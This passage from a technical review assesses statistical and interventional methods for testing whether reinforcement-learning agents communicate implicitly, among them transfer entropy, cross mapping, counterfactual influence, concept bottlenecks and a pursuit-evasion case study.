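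James, Barnett and Crutchfield (2015), in *Information Flows?*, question whether transfer entropy measures a transfer. In their first example, X and Y are sequences of zeros and ones. X is random, and each new value of Y is 1 if the previous values of X and Y differ and 0 if they are the same. The transfer entropy from X to Y is 1 bit, but neither X's past alone nor Y's past alone helps predict Y. Only the two together predict it, so James and colleagues object to calling X the source of that bit.

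The public-rule pair has the same structure, since the receiver's door depends on the step and the coin toss together. Conditional mutual information gives a full bit, which is the right answer for deciding whether the receiver listens, because a different step would have led to a different door. The objection matters more when researchers add up such numbers and report how much information moved from one agent to another.

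In their second example, X and Y are both random and determine a third sequence, Z, by the same rule. The transfer entropy is zero from X to Z and from Y to Z, even though X and Y together determine Z completely. A third robot would produce this pattern if it went left when its two partners had made the same move and right when they had not. Comparing the robots two at a time would not detect this dependence.

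James and colleagues trace both problems to a common misunderstanding of conditioning. Conditioning on a variable removes the information it shares with another, but it also adds any information available only from the two together. *Modes of Information Flow* (2018) describes the resulting choice between measures for time series. Time-lagged mutual information mixes one process's own contribution with information that both pasts share, while transfer entropy mixes that contribution with information available only from the two pasts together.

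### Convergent cross mapping

Convergent cross mapping comes from the study of deterministic systems, in which the present state fixes the future. It relies on Takens' theorem, which implies that the history of one variable is often enough to reconstruct the state of the whole system. To test whether a leader influences a follower, a researcher works backwards from the follower:

1. Take the follower's position at each moment together with its positions at several earlier moments. Each such list is a point in a space with several dimensions, and the points together trace out a shape.
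2. For a given moment, find the nearest points on that shape. These are the other times when the follower had been moving in a similar way.
3. Look up where the leader was at those times and average its positions, giving closer points more weight. The average is an estimate of where the leader is at the given moment.
4. Do this for every moment and calculate the correlation between the estimated and actual positions of the leader.
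5. Repeat with longer and longer stretches of data. If the correlation rises and levels off at a positive value, the method concludes that the leader influences the follower.

The test uses the follower's history to predict the leader because, if the leader influences the follower, the follower's movements contain traces of what the leader did. *System Level Analysis and Management of Orbital Debris Using Empirical Dynamic Modeling* (2026) explains a successful test as one in which information about the cause could be recovered from a reconstruction that used only the effect. To test for influence in the other direction, the researcher swaps the two series.

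Noise weakens the method by blurring the shape, so the nearest points may no longer be moments when the system was in a similar state. In *Inferring causality from noisy time series data*, Mønster, Fusaroli and colleagues (2016) tested the method on pairs of simple chaotic equations whose influence on each other they controlled. Adding noise made the estimates less accurate but had less effect on how quickly they converged. The method also failed to find the correct direction of influence when the two series were synchronised, and sometimes when the influence was of intermediate strength.

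*Decomposing causality into its synergistic, unique, and redundant components* (2024) also reports that cross mapping underperforms on random processes. This is a serious limitation for reinforcement learning, where many policies choose actions at random according to assigned probabilities. The synchronised case is also worrying, because researchers most want to study closely coordinated agents. Barton, Waytowich and colleagues (2018) warn in *Measuring collaborative emergent behavior in multiagent reinforcement learning* that a third factor, such as a shared prey, can make cross mapping misleading, just as it does mutual information.

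### Small samples and shuffled controls

All the information formulas use the true probabilities, but researchers have to estimate these from counts. The simplest method, the plug-in estimator, treats the observed frequencies as the true probabilities. Even when two agents act independently, some pairs of actions will by chance occur together more often than expected. Because the plug-in estimate of mutual information can never be negative, these errors do not cancel out over repeated experiments, and the estimate is too high on average.

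For independent agents with Kₓ and Kᵧ possible actions and N independent samples, the error is approximately

(Kₓ − 1)(Kᵧ − 1) / (2N ln 2) bits.

If a researcher sorts each agent's heading into 8 bins and has 500 samples, the estimate will be about 49/693, or 0.07 bits, too high. With 16 bins per agent, the formula gives an error of about 0.32 bits, which could easily be mistaken for moderate communication. The formula is only rough with 16 bins, because the 500 samples are spread over 256 combinations, fewer than two for each. The true error is also larger than the formula gives if the samples are consecutive steps of one chase, because each step resembles the one before and adds little new evidence.

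Conditioning on the receiver's observation makes this error larger. If the observation has 8 equally common values, the 500 samples split into 8 groups of about 62, and the error with 8 action bins rises from 0.07 to about 0.57 bits. So although the conditional measure gives the right answers for the three pairs in the two-door game, it is also one of the most likely to give false positives when data are scarce.

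A shuffled control estimates this error from the data. The researcher randomly reassigns the receiver's actions to different rounds and recalculates the measure. Shuffling breaks any link with the sender but keeps the frequency of each action. Repeating the process a thousand times shows what values to expect from independent agents. If the real value is higher than 95 per cent of the shuffled ones, chance is an unlikely explanation.

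A shuffled control has to preserve each agent's own motion while breaking the link between agents. Shuffling the individual steps of a chase destroys both, so two unrelated agents with smooth paths may score higher than the control and appear coordinated. Shifting one agent's whole series in time, or pairing it with a partner's series from another episode, keeps the motion intact.

A simple shuffle also cannot rule out a common cause. In the independent pair, reassigning doors to random rounds breaks their link to the prize as well as to the step. The shuffled value falls to nearly zero, so the real value of 1 bit looks highly significant even though neither agent has informed the other. Shuffling only among rounds in which the receiver observed the same thing avoids this error. For the independent pair, this leaves every door unchanged, so the shuffled value is also 1 bit and the test gives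 no evidence of communication.

### Messages that predicted actions but had no effect

In 2019, Lowe and colleagues showed in matrix-game experiments that a strong statistical dependence can arise in training without communication. In a matrix game, two agents choose actions simultaneously, and a table gives each agent's reward for every combination of actions. Lowe and colleagues used tables with 2, 4 or 8 actions per agent and added an explicit channel with 4, 6 or 10 symbols and no penalty for using it. In each round, both agents saw both reward tables, exchanged one symbol each and then acted. Their interests only partly overlapped.

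When the rewards stayed the same in every round, the agents did not learn to communicate. When their interests were partly shared, each agent settled on a single action. Lowe and colleagues then drew new rewards at random every round, which made the partner's action harder to predict, and the messages came to depend on the sender's next action. With two actions per agent, speaker consistency was about 0.19 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits), compared with 0.001 for messages chosen at random. One agent in a typical pair seemed to be announcing what it would do.

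The partners were not using the messages. When Lowe and colleagues changed the message in 1,000 test games, the partner's action probabilities hardly changed in 89 per cent of the games with two actions, 98 per cent with four and 99.9 per cent with eight. They then trained new agents whose messages were replaced by random symbols before delivery, so nothing an agent sent could affect its partner during training. The messages the agents sent, before replacement, still predicted the sender's actions just as well. The table gives speaker consistency in nats.

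| Training condition | 2 actions | 4 actions | 8 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.202 | 0.510 | 0.541 |
| Random symbols delivered | 0.198 | 0.487 | 0.597 |
| Message output left untrained | 0.171 | 0.428 | 0.686 |
| Separate network for messages | 0.028 | 0.124 | 0.020 |

Lowe and colleagues attribute the pattern to the network's design. One set of layers processed the reward tables, and two final layers used the output, one to choose the action and one to choose the message. For the agent to choose good actions, the shared layers had to separate situations that called for different actions. Any message layer using their output would tend to separate the same situations, even with random weights. Two further tests support this explanation. The dependence remained when they never trained the message layer, and it nearly vanished when a separate network produced the messages. They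 describe it as disappearing completely, although with four actions about a quarter of it remained.

The partners appear to have ignored the information in the messages because it added almost nothing to what they could already predict from the reward tables. A small network trained to predict an agent's action from those tables was about as accurate without the agent's message as with it.

Agents that remembered the previous five rounds and were trained with a different algorithm showed the same pattern, so the result does not depend on having no memory. Lowe and colleagues suggest that the pattern could occur wherever actions and messages share layers, which was common practice, but they do not claim that it happens often.

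This problem affects implicit communication even more. An agent without a channel produces all its movements from one network, so its early movements will usually predict its later ones. The matrix games show that such a dependence can appear even when the agent has no chance to benefit from it during training.

### Synergy in groups

Work on larger groups has turned to partial information decomposition, which splits the mutual information between two sources, X₁ and X₂, and a target Y into four parts: what only X₁ provides, what only X₂ provides, what either provides alone (redundancy) and what only the two together provide (synergy). For the public-rule pair, the step and the coin toss together provide 1 bit about the receiver's door, all of it synergy.

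Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, used this approach to test whether groups of AI agents are more than a collection of individuals. The agents were language models following written instructions, mainly copies of GPT-4.1, and were not trained together by reinforcement learning. In each round, ten agents each proposed a whole number, and the sum had to match a hidden target. They could not exchange messages or see one another's guesses, and after each round they learned only whether the sum was too high or too low. If all ten react the same way, the total swings back and forth past the target, so it helps if some adjust more than others.

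Riedl ran 200 groups in each of three conditions. In the first, the agents received only the rules. In the second, each also received a persona with details such as an occupation and personality. In the third, they received personas and an instruction to think about what the other agents might do.

One test measured the synergy between two agents' current guesses in predicting their next pair of guesses, and took the median over all pairs in the group. Another compared the group as a whole with its members:

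S = I(Vₜ; Vₜ₊₁) − Σ I(Xₖ,ₜ; Vₜ₊₁),

where V is the group's error and Xₖ is agent k's guess, measured from an equal share of the target. A positive S means that the group's current error predicts its next error better than the members' separate contributions added together. Redundancy counts against the group here, because the sum subtracts the same information once for every member that provides it. S can therefore be negative even when there is synergy.

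Riedl compared the results with two kinds of shuffled data. One broke the link between guesses and particular agents, to test whether the group depended on stable individual roles. The other shifted the agents' guesses in time relative to one another, which preserved each agent's pattern but broke the alignment between agents. Because the games were short, Riedl sorted guesses into two bins and used estimators that reduce small-sample bias.

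Only about 3.5 per cent of groups had an S significant at the 5 per cent level, fewer than expected by chance, but combining the probabilities from all 600 groups gave a highly significant result (p < 10⁻¹⁶). The evidence comes from a slight shift across many groups rather than from a few that stand out, and a small systematic error in the shuffled comparison could produce a similar shift. Corrected estimates of S were above zero in all three conditions, but the evidence was weakest (p = 0.02) where agents had been told to think about one another. That was also the only condition in which guesses from sets of three agents reliably predicted the group's next error. Success rates did not differ significantly between the conditions.

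In *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, Riedl and Rosas (2026) argue that researchers should adopt such tests generally. Researchers use "synergy" and "emergence" for many different things, including a team that outperforms its members and a circuit spread across a neural network, so their claims are hard to compare or refute. Riedl and Rosas propose calling a system's behaviour emergent only if the system carries synergistic information about outcomes that matter for its task. This definition would at least make claims of emergence easier to test.

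The main difficulty is that the decomposition has four unknown parts and only three equations, so researchers must choose a definition of redundancy to complete it. Riedl and Rosas acknowledge that some of the properties people want from such a definition are incompatible and that no definition is best for every purpose. A common choice sets redundancy equal to the smaller of the two amounts that the sources provide separately. Synergy then follows from

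synergy = I(X₁, X₂; Y) − I(X₁; Y) − I(X₂; Y) + redundancy.

This choice can produce a positive synergy estimate for unrelated agents. For example, each agent in a large set of pairs might pick left or right at random and then keep to it. A pair's current actions then predict its next actions perfectly, which is 2 bits, and each agent's action provides 1 of them. The smaller of these two contributions is 1 bit, so 1 bit counts as redundant under the rule, even though the two bits concern different agents. The equation then gives 2 − 1 − 1 + 1 = 1 bit of synergy. Riedl used this rule to check the main analysis and said it makes synergy estimates more conservative because it tends to overstate redundancy. The equation implies the opposite, since any excess redundancy raises synergy by the same amount. Comparison with shuffled data is therefore essential. Re-pairing these agents at random would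 also give 1 bit, which would show that the synergy estimate didn't depend on which agents were paired.

Synergy between agents is different from communication. If two agents in separate rooms each toss a coin and their team wins when the coins match, neither toss alone predicts the result, but the two together determine it. The tosses have 1 bit of synergy about the result, although neither agent has learned anything from the other. In the two-door game, the signalling pair communicates without synergy, because the sender's step alone reveals which door the receiver will open.

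Riedl's agents could have coordinated without passing information to one another, since they were copies of the same model reacting to the same feedback. But the feedback depended on their guesses, so it could also have given each agent a little information about the others' guesses. The synergy tests do not distinguish between these possibilities.

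## Which interventions show that one agent acts on another's signal?

In a simulation, a researcher can return to a moment in an episode, change one agent's action and see whether the other agent responds differently. For example, a sender in the two-door game that always steps towards the prize never steps right when the prize is on the left, so logs of its normal behaviour don't include the receiver's response to that combination. A researcher can put the prize on the left, make the sender step right and let the receiver choose. If the receiver opens the right-hand door, it is following the sender's step.

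This kind of edit also rules out common causes. The prize, or the target in a chase, stays the same, as does any shared influence that nobody recorded, so none of these can explain a change in the receiver's choice. The researcher can also read the probability of each action directly from the receiver's network, which avoids the upward bias of estimating mutual information from small samples.

### The counterfactual test

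The test compares what the listener does after its partner's real action with what it would have done if the partner had acted differently:

1. Stop the simulation just before the listener acts. Save its observation and the internal state of its network, which holds its memory of earlier steps.
2. Read from the network the probability of each action the listener might take.
3. Replace the partner's action with another one, keep everything else fixed, and read the probabilities again.
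4. Do the same for the partner's remaining actions. Average all the results, including the one for the real action, and weight each by how likely the partner was to act that way.
5. Measure how far the probabilities after the real action differ from this average.

The usual measure of the difference is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(a) log₂ [ P(a) / Q(a) ],

where P(a) is the probability of action a after the partner's real action and Q(a) is its average probability from step 4. The divergence is zero if the two distributions are the same. Comparing two of the partner's actions directly could give an infinite value, since a receiver that always follows the step gives one door a probability of zero. The average avoids this because it includes the response to the real action.

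Jaques and colleagues write the influence of agent k on the other agents as

cₖ = Σⱼ D[ p(aⱼ | aₖ, sⱼ, uⱼ) ‖ p(aⱼ | sⱼ, uⱼ) ],

where aₖ is k's action, aⱼ is the action of another agent j, sⱼ is what j observes and uⱼ is the state of j's memory. The second distribution is the average from step 4,

p(aⱼ | sⱼ, uⱼ) = Σ p(aⱼ | ã, sⱼ, uⱼ) p(ã | sⱼ, uⱼ),

with the sum running over every action ã that k could have taken. They devised the formula as a training reward, but it works equally well as a test of finished agents.

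Suppose the sender in the two-door game steps right half the time. The receiver opens the right-hand door 90 per cent of the time after a step right and 20 per cent of the time after a step left, so the average is 55 per cent. After a step right, the influence is

0.9 log₂ (0.9 / 0.55) + 0.1 log₂ (0.1 / 0.45) ≈ 0.42 bits.

After a step left, the value is about 0.37 bits, which gives a mean of 0.40. A receiver that always followed the step would score 1 bit, and one that ignored it would score 0.

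Jaques and colleagues distinguish this counterfactual from the more common kind of intervention, which estimates the average effect of changing an action across all situations. A counterfactual concerns one situation, so it can show when in an episode the listener was responding. In their setup, the listener received the other agent's current action as a direct input, even when that agent was out of sight, so they could replace that input without changing anything else. This required the influencing agent to act first, and in this basic version no agent could both influence others and be influenced.

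### The causal influence of communication

Lowe and colleagues developed a closely related measure for explicit messages, called the causal influence of communication. Their algorithm generates a test game, runs the listener once with each possible message, and calculates the mutual information between message and action within that game. It then averages the results over many games. Unlike instantaneous coordination, the measure can therefore detect the influence of messages on a listener whose best reply changes from game to game.

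The result depends on the probability the algorithm assigns to each message. The published version takes these probabilities from the sender's policy, given what the sender observes. In the two-door game, the prize determines the sender's step, so the measured influence is zero however closely the receiver follows that step. Conditioning on the full state has the same drawback. The formula of Jaques and colleagues uses the probabilities given what the receiver observes, and a receiver that cannot see the prize should expect either step. A third option is to give every action equal weight. The table applies all three to the pairs from the two-door game.

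| Pair | Weights given the receiver's observation | Weights from the sender's policy | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signalling | 1 bit | 0 | 1 bit |
| Independent | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Public rule | 1 bit | 0 | 1 bit |

The figures that Lowe and colleagues published also need care, because they seem to include a constant unrelated to influence. When the message has no effect, mutual information should be zero, but their measure gives 1.386, 1.792 or 2.303 nats, depending on the size of the game. These are the natural logarithms of 4, 6 and 10, the numbers of symbols available. Subtracting the constant from their averages leaves 0.022 nats with two actions per agent, 0.005 with four and 0.000 with eight. The corrected figures support their conclusion that the agents almost entirely ignored one another's messages, but the correction matters when comparing their results with other studies.

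### What else an edit can change

The replacement action may never occur in the same situation during normal play. Suppose a receiver can see the prize but has learned to follow the sender's step. Its influence score with equal weights is 1 bit, but measuring this requires showing it a prize on one side and a step to the other. Training never included that combination, so the network's response to it could be arbitrary. Researchers can avoid this problem by drawing the replacement from actions the sender takes in other situations that look the same to the receiver. The ordinary signalling pair passes this test, since its receiver sees only the step. No such replacement exists for the receiver that sees the prize. It may well be acting on the step, but it learns nothing from the step that it could not already see.

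Replacing an action can also change the physical situation. If one of two robots carrying a box pulls left instead of right, the box may drag its partner off course. In a chase, a pursuer that moves elsewhere may turn the target, and the other pursuer may then respond to the target. The researcher can separate these effects in a simulation. In one run, the listener sees a different partner movement while the world stays as it was. In another, the partner moves differently but the listener receives the sensor readings from the original run. Only a response in the first run can come from information about the partner. The separation is clean for a single step but harder to maintain over more steps, because what the listener observes increasingly differs from the actual state of the world.

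A pursuer may respond to its partner's swing only several steps later, so a one-step test would miss the response. Testing every sequence of partner actions quickly becomes impossible, because five actions over ten steps give nearly ten million sequences. Lowe and colleagues suggest sampling a small set of messages from the sender's policy and following the behaviour of nearby agents over a limited period. A practical version is to run two copies of the simulation from the same saved state with the same random numbers, change the partner's movement in one, and measure how far the listener's paths diverge. But once the listener has moved differently, its observations also differ, so a large divergence late in the run could have grown from a small early response.

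### Hiding the partner or retraining without it

Researchers often make a cruder change and remove the partner from the listener's observation altogether. If they do this to a trained policy, they learn whether that policy depends on seeing the partner. They can also train a new policy that never sees the partner to learn whether agents can do as well without that information.

Removing a signal after training can give a different result from training without it. A receiver that sees the prize but follows the sender's step may choose badly when the step is removed, while a receiver that never saw the step would learn to go straight for the prize. Lowe and colleagues also warn that neural networks are very sensitive to unfamiliar inputs. Setting a message to zero may make a policy fail even if the messages contained nothing useful. They recommend training with and without the channel from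 the start when the aim is to measure how much communication improves reward.

Agents retrained without the ability to communicate may find a fixed convention that earns just as much, so equal rewards don't show that the original agents weren't communicating. A gap in reward is more informative. When Grupen trained teams of three pursuers that could not see their team-mates, the teams failed to catch the target at 0.8 of its speed or below. Pursuers that could see one another still succeeded at half the target's speed. Seeing team-mates therefore helped a great deal at those speeds, at least with that training method, but the comparison does not show whether any pursuer moved in a particular way to inform the others.

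### Concept bottlenecks

A researcher with access to an agent's network weights can check whether its partner's messages can affect it at all. Lowe and colleagues point out that if every weight on the incoming messages is zero, the agent cannot be listening. Nonzero weights, however, don't prove that it is listening. In their matrix games, agents mostly ignored messages even though the weights on them were about as large as the weights on the reward tables.

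Grupen's thesis makes the inside of the network easier to test by building in a concept bottleneck. This is a layer that has to predict a set of named facts, such as a team-mate's position or the direction it is facing. The rest of the network chooses an action from these predictions alone. Training minimises

L = L_RL + λ Σ L(cⱼ, ĉⱼ),

where L_RL is the ordinary reinforcement-learning loss, cⱼ is the true value of fact j according to the simulator, ĉⱼ is the agent's estimate, and λ sets how much accurate estimates matter. After training, the researcher overwrites one or more estimates, in the simplest case with zero, and measures how much reward the team loses.

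Grupen tested this in Collaborative Cooking, a game from the Melting Pot suite in which agents fetch tomatoes, fill cooking pots and deliver soup. One kitchen had ingredients and tools on both sides, so two agents could either share the work or cook separately. Grupen trained ten policies with λ = 0.1 and ran each for 100 test episodes with each of five random seeds. In one pair that shared the work, one agent brought tomatoes to the pot while the other carried dishes to and from it. Overwriting all of these agents' estimates of each other caused a severe loss of reward, but the same edit did not reduce the reward of a pair that cooked at opposite ends of the kitchen.

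In a kitchen where an impassable divider forced agents to hand items across, overwriting the estimates about team-mates brought reward close to zero for every policy. In two kitchens where passing items over a counter was efficient but not essential, rewards fell substantially without reaching zero.

To find idle agents, Grupen overwrote each agent's estimates about itself, including its position. An agent needs these estimates to contribute to the task, so the team should lose reward when a contributing agent's estimates are wrong. The loss was large when both agents were productive, and small but noticeable when only one was productive but the two shared a workspace. When one agent never moved, overwriting its estimates made no difference. Using both edits therefore distinguishes an agent that works without watching its partner from one that does no work.

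When Grupen overwrote the work-sharing agents' estimates about a team-mate one at a time, only the estimate of the direction it was facing mattered for reward. To check whether the edit had just produced an unfamiliar input, Grupen replaced the estimate with the network's typical output for the direction each team-mate faced most often. Reward still fell, as it did when the replacement indicated other directions. After retraining without direction as a concept, the agents relied mainly on whether the team-mate was holding soup. However, the check covers each estimate separately, and a familiar direction can still be impossible given the team-mate's position or what it is carrying.

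These results have a more basic problem as evidence of communication, because an estimate about a team-mate does not always use information from that team-mate. Each agent saw only its own position and direction and the five-by-five window of cells around it. When its team-mate was outside that window, the agent had to base the estimate on its own situation and on regularities it had learned in training. To show a link, the researcher would have to change what the team-mate does and check that the estimate changes too. This method also classifies two agents with fixed roles as uncoordinated if neither uses information about the other, which is correct for communication but not for coordination in general.

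Lost reward can also be misleading about who depends on whom. In Clean Up, another Melting Pot game, agents eat apples that grow only if someone cleans a river. Under Grupen's edits, the rewards of agents 1 and 2 rose and fell together, as if the two were coordinating, but a statistical analysis of all the edits found no direct link between them. Agent 1 decided when to go for apples using its estimates of the nearest pollution and the direction of agent 4, which cleaned the river. When either estimate was wrong, agent 1 collided with agent 2.

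In the kitchens, agents with the bottleneck performed as well as ordinary agents when λ was 0.5 or lower. Larger values reduced performance, and at 5 or above reward fell to zero in all but the basic kitchen. The bottleneck might also carry hidden information alongside the named facts. Grupen tested for this in Clean Up by replacing every estimate with the true value. Reward fell slightly, which suggests that some hidden information was present but that the agents depended mostly on the named facts.

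### Probes and activation edits

Most trained agents have no such layer. To study them, researchers can use a probe, a small model that predicts some fact from the activity inside a trained network. A successful probe shows that the network contains the information, but not that the agent uses it. For instance, a pursuer that sees its partner will nearly always encode the partner's position somewhere in its network.

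Editing the receiver's internal activity tests whether that activity affects its choice. In the two-door game, a researcher could record the receiver's activity after a step left, then copy one layer of it into a round with a step right. If the receiver now opens the left-hand door, that layer carries the effect of the step. This method, called activation patching, is less likely to produce meaningless inputs than setting values to zero, because both sets of activity come from normal play. Mixing them can still create a combination that normal play doesn't produce.

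Poupart, Beynier and Maudet (2025), in *Perspectives for Direct Interpretability in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, argued that researchers should apply interpretability methods to trained multi-agent policies, and described existing work on interpreting these policies as anecdotal. They proposed using causal edits to find out how agents derive meaning from learned messages, and probes to track how each agent's abilities appear and disappear during training. The paper outlines future research and does not report experiments. They also warned that these methods can produce convincing but false explanations, and that there is no known correct explanation to check them against.

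A 2026 experiment shows what activation edits can do with a team of robots. Das, Chiu and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Multirobot Behavior via Closed-Loop Affine Activation Editing*, started with a policy that flew eight simulated quadrotors to their goals around obstacles. Each robot observed its two nearest neighbours. Das and colleagues took the activity at the point where the network combined information about the robot, its neighbours and the obstacles, and broke it down into features, only a few of which were active at once. They then picked the features that correlated most consistently with a behaviour, such as how closely four robots formed a square. A second policy, which they trained by reinforcement learning, adjusted each chosen feature ℓ at every step by the rule

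ℓ′ = mℓ + c,

while the original network's weights stayed fixed. With these edits, the robots held a formation that the original policy had never learned, both in simulation and in physical tests.

The features affected how the robots flew, but the experiment was not designed to test communication. The second policy received its own information about where team-mates were, so it could have produced the formation even if the original policy had made little use of its neighbours. A test of implicit communication would change only the features that represent a neighbour's movement and check whether the robot responded as if the neighbour had moved that way.

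Other recent work is further from such a test. *Generalized Intention Modeling in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Odrowaz-Sypniewski, Bayrooti and colleagues, 2026) builds predictions about other agents into the network from the start. Separate parts of the network learn to predict opponents' actions, opponents' observations, future states and the agent's own future rewards, and the policy receives a weighted mixture. Overwriting one part would be an obvious next experiment, but the design is meant to improve play against opponents. *Mind Your Own Role* (2026) looks for patterns of activity that correspond to roles in teams of language models, which is closer to finding a division of labour than a signal.

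### An order for the tests

In the earlier example, two pursuers close in on a target from opposite sides. The one that swings out early is the leader, and the other is the follower. The tests below can distinguish between the four explanations for their pincer movement, but they cannot show whether a signal is deliberate or whether agents from other training runs would understand it.

1. **Change what the follower sees of the leader.** Show the follower a leader position from another episode in which the target was in much the same place, and keep the follower's memory and the rest of its observation fixed. Compare its action probabilities, then repeat the edit over several steps. A response rules out fixed roles and a common cause as the whole explanation. If there is no response in a wide range of situations, cue-reading and signalling are unlikely, at least over the period tested.

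2. **Change the target.** Keep the leader where it is and alter the target's heading. A follower that turns with the target is reacting to a common cause, while one that keeps to its usual side regardless has a fixed role. This test is worth running even if the follower responded to the leader, because a follower can do both.

3. **Change what only the leader knows.** Place an obstacle where the leader can see it and the follower cannot, and let the leader move as it normally would. If the follower adjusts to the obstacle when it can see the leader but not when its view of the leader stays frozen, information has passed between them. This rules out a follower that reacts to the leader's movements without learning anything from them.

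4. **Measure captures.** Give the follower misleading leader positions throughout the chase, and separately retrain the pair with the leader hidden. A loss in the first case shows that the trained follower relies on the leader. A loss in the second suggests that the pair cannot easily replace the information with fixed roles. If neither change reduces captures, training had little reason to favour a signal.

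5. **Retrain the leader when it has nothing to tell.** During training, give the follower the leader's intended route directly. The follower can still take the other flank, so the leader's movements have much the same physical effects as before, but they no longer need to inform anyone. If the early, wide swing still develops, it was probably a cue. If it disappears over many training runs while captures stay as frequent, it was a signal.

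The last test works best when sending the signal is penalized. In the two-door game, if the receiver could see the prize, the sender would learn to stop stepping right because of the penalty. Without the penalty, the sender could keep stepping right by chance, and the test could misclassify a signal as a cue.

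## Do pursuing agents signal with their positions?

In an experiment published in 2022 that closely resembles the pincer movement, Grupen and colleagues trained three pursuers to catch a faster evader. They argued that the pursuers coordinated by exchanging implicit signals, meaning information in their positions. The trained pursuers caught an evader that every comparison strategy failed to catch. However, much of the argument for communication relies on a statistic that also rises when pursuers ignore one another.

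### Three pursuers and a faster evader

The chase takes place on a torus, a flat area whose opposite edges join, so an agent that leaves on the right comes back on the left. A faster evader could run away forever on an open plane, but on a torus the pursuers can regroup and try again. At each step, every agent picks a heading, turns to it instantly and moves at its maximum speed.

The evader does not learn. It always chooses the heading θ that minimises

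U(θ) = Σ (1/rᵢ) cos(θ − θᵢ),

where rᵢ is the distance to pursuer i and θᵢ is the direction in which that pursuer lies. The cosine is 1 if the evader runs straight at a pursuer and −1 if it runs directly away, and dividing by distance gives nearby pursuers more weight. If three pursuers are equally far away to the east, north and west, the terms for east and west cancel, and the evader runs south.

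More generally, if an arrow of length 1/rᵢ points from the evader towards each pursuer, the evader runs in the direction opposite to the sum of the arrows. If the pursuers are equally far away and 120 degrees apart, the arrows cancel and the rule gives no direction. A slow team can therefore benefit from keeping the arrows balanced as it closes in, which is easier if each pursuer can see the others.

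The team receives a reward of 50 for a capture and −0.1 for every other step. All three pursuers see everyone's position and heading. Since none of them has private observations to share, the most useful information one could signal to another is its next action.

Each pursuer learned independently using deep deterministic policy gradients (DDPG), in which one network chooses actions and another, the critic, estimates the future reward. The finished policy is deterministic, so it always picks the same heading in the same situation. Untrained pursuers slower than the evader almost never catch it, so they have almost no successes to learn from. Grupen and colleagues therefore used two curricula, which make training easier at first.

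In the first curriculum, the pursuers began at 1.2 times the evader's speed, and this ratio fell to 0.4 over eight training sessions. Within a session, the ratio at epoch i was

v(i) = v_target + (v₀ − v_target) · max(1 − i/15,000, 0),

so it fell steadily from its starting value v₀ for 15,000 epochs and then stayed at the target. The second curriculum applied only early in the first session. Each pursuer ran straight at the evader while its networks learned from the resulting captures.

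In a comparison across ten random seeds, only the combination of the two curricula worked. Pursuers trained with neither curriculum, at a fixed ratio of 0.7, never earned a positive reward. The speed curriculum alone produced occasional captures, but too few for the pursuers to improve, and the straight-line chases alone also failed.

The curricula may also have helped the pursuers learn from one another. A pursuer that has learned to run at the evader moves predictably, so its team-mates can use its movements as a cue before any pursuer has learned to signal.

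### Captures at half the evader's speed

Grupen and colleagues compared the main trained team with three others over 100 chases at each speed, repeated with five random seeds. In the Greedy team, every pursuer runs straight at the evader and ignores its team-mates. The Partial team has the same training as the main team, but each pursuer observes only itself and the evader. The Pincer team follows a hand-written rule that uses everyone's position.

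On the torus, a pursuer can approach the evader directly or by crossing one or more edges, and Pincer considers nine such routes for each pursuer. At every step, it checks all 9³ = 729 combinations and picks the one that maximizes the evader's lowest available U. This leaves the three arrows as close to balanced as the routes allow. Each pursuer then heads straight for the evader along its chosen route.

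The table also describes the angles from which pursuers made their captures, based on 100 successful chases for each team.

| Team | Uses team-mates' positions | Captures | Angles at capture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | No | Drop off at equal speed | Evenly spread |
| Partial | Cannot see them | Fail at 0.8 of the evader's speed or below | Each pursuer keeps to one angle |
| Pincer | Yes, by design | Fail at 0.8 or below | Evenly spread |
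| Trained with full view | Can see them | Succeed even at 0.5 | Each pursuer has a usual angle but varies it |

The Partial team settled into rigid roles, which worked when the evader was no faster than the pursuers but failed when it was much faster. The fully trained pursuers also had roles, but they adjusted their positions during the chase. The difference in captures between these two teams is the study's best evidence that pursuers used what they saw of one another.

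Even so, this difference measures the value of seeing team-mates directly, and the Partial team may still have had some implicit communication. Grupen and colleagues class this team as unable to communicate implicitly, but its pursuers observed the evader's heading, which depends on where all three pursuers are. A pursuer that knows its own position can therefore learn something about its hidden team-mates from the way the evader runs.

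The comparison with Pincer is harder to interpret. Grupen and colleagues take outperforming a strategy to mean having better coordination, a greater capacity for implicit communication, or both. But Pincer and the trained team had the same information about everyone's position, so the trained team must have used it better. For example, the trained pursuers sometimes moved away from the evader, apparently to keep their formation, whereas Pincer always sends every pursuer towards it.

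Grupen, Lee and Selman had also classified Pincer differently in an earlier paper, *Low-Bandwidth Communication Emerges Naturally in Multi-Agent Learning Systems* (2020). They wrote that the rule did not support communication. From the fact that trained pursuers outperformed it, they concluded that encircling the prey was not enough and that pursuers also needed to exchange information. The 2022 paper lists the same rule as capable of implicit communication. If that is right, Pincer's failure cannot show what happens when pursuers do not communicate.

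In this game, the evader reacts to every pursuer's position, so almost any movement that could inform a team-mate also changes where the evader runs. A pursuer could learn the movement for that effect alone. This includes moving away from the evader, which may look like signalling because the pursuer gives up ground.

### Influence scores and phantom coordination

Grupen and colleagues looked for signalling more directly by measuring instantaneous coordination, the mutual information between one pursuer's heading and another's next heading, averaged over all steps and pairs of pursuers. The trained team's score increased as the pursuers became slower relative to the evader, reaching 0.375 bits per step. The comparison teams' scores never exceeded 0.15. Grupen and colleagues describe these figures as information that the pursuers exchanged.

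The score does not account for the evader, although all three pursuers observe it and may turn whenever it turns. Because the trained policies are deterministic, all of the measured dependence comes from changes in the situation during the chases. These include changes in both team-mates' positions and the evader's position, which the score does not separate.

Grupen and colleagues found an example of this problem in their own results. The Greedy team's score rose slightly at low speeds, although its pursuers ignore one another by design. The researchers called this phantom coordination. In one chase at 0.4 of the evader's speed, the three Greedy pursuers formed a triangle around the evader for 60 steps. One pursuer was equally far from the evader in both directions around the torus and kept switching between left and right, while the other two approached from above and below. The evader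 zigzagged between them until a gap opened.

They explain the rise as an effect of averaging, since periods like this one raise the score for the whole chase. The evader's rule suggests a more general explanation. When one Greedy pursuer moves, the evader changes course and the other pursuers turn to follow it, so one pursuer influences the others through the evader. This influence takes more than one step, but a formation that lasts 60 steps gives the headings plenty of time to become correlated. Moving one pursuer would therefore change the others' paths, but showing them a false position for that pursuer would not.

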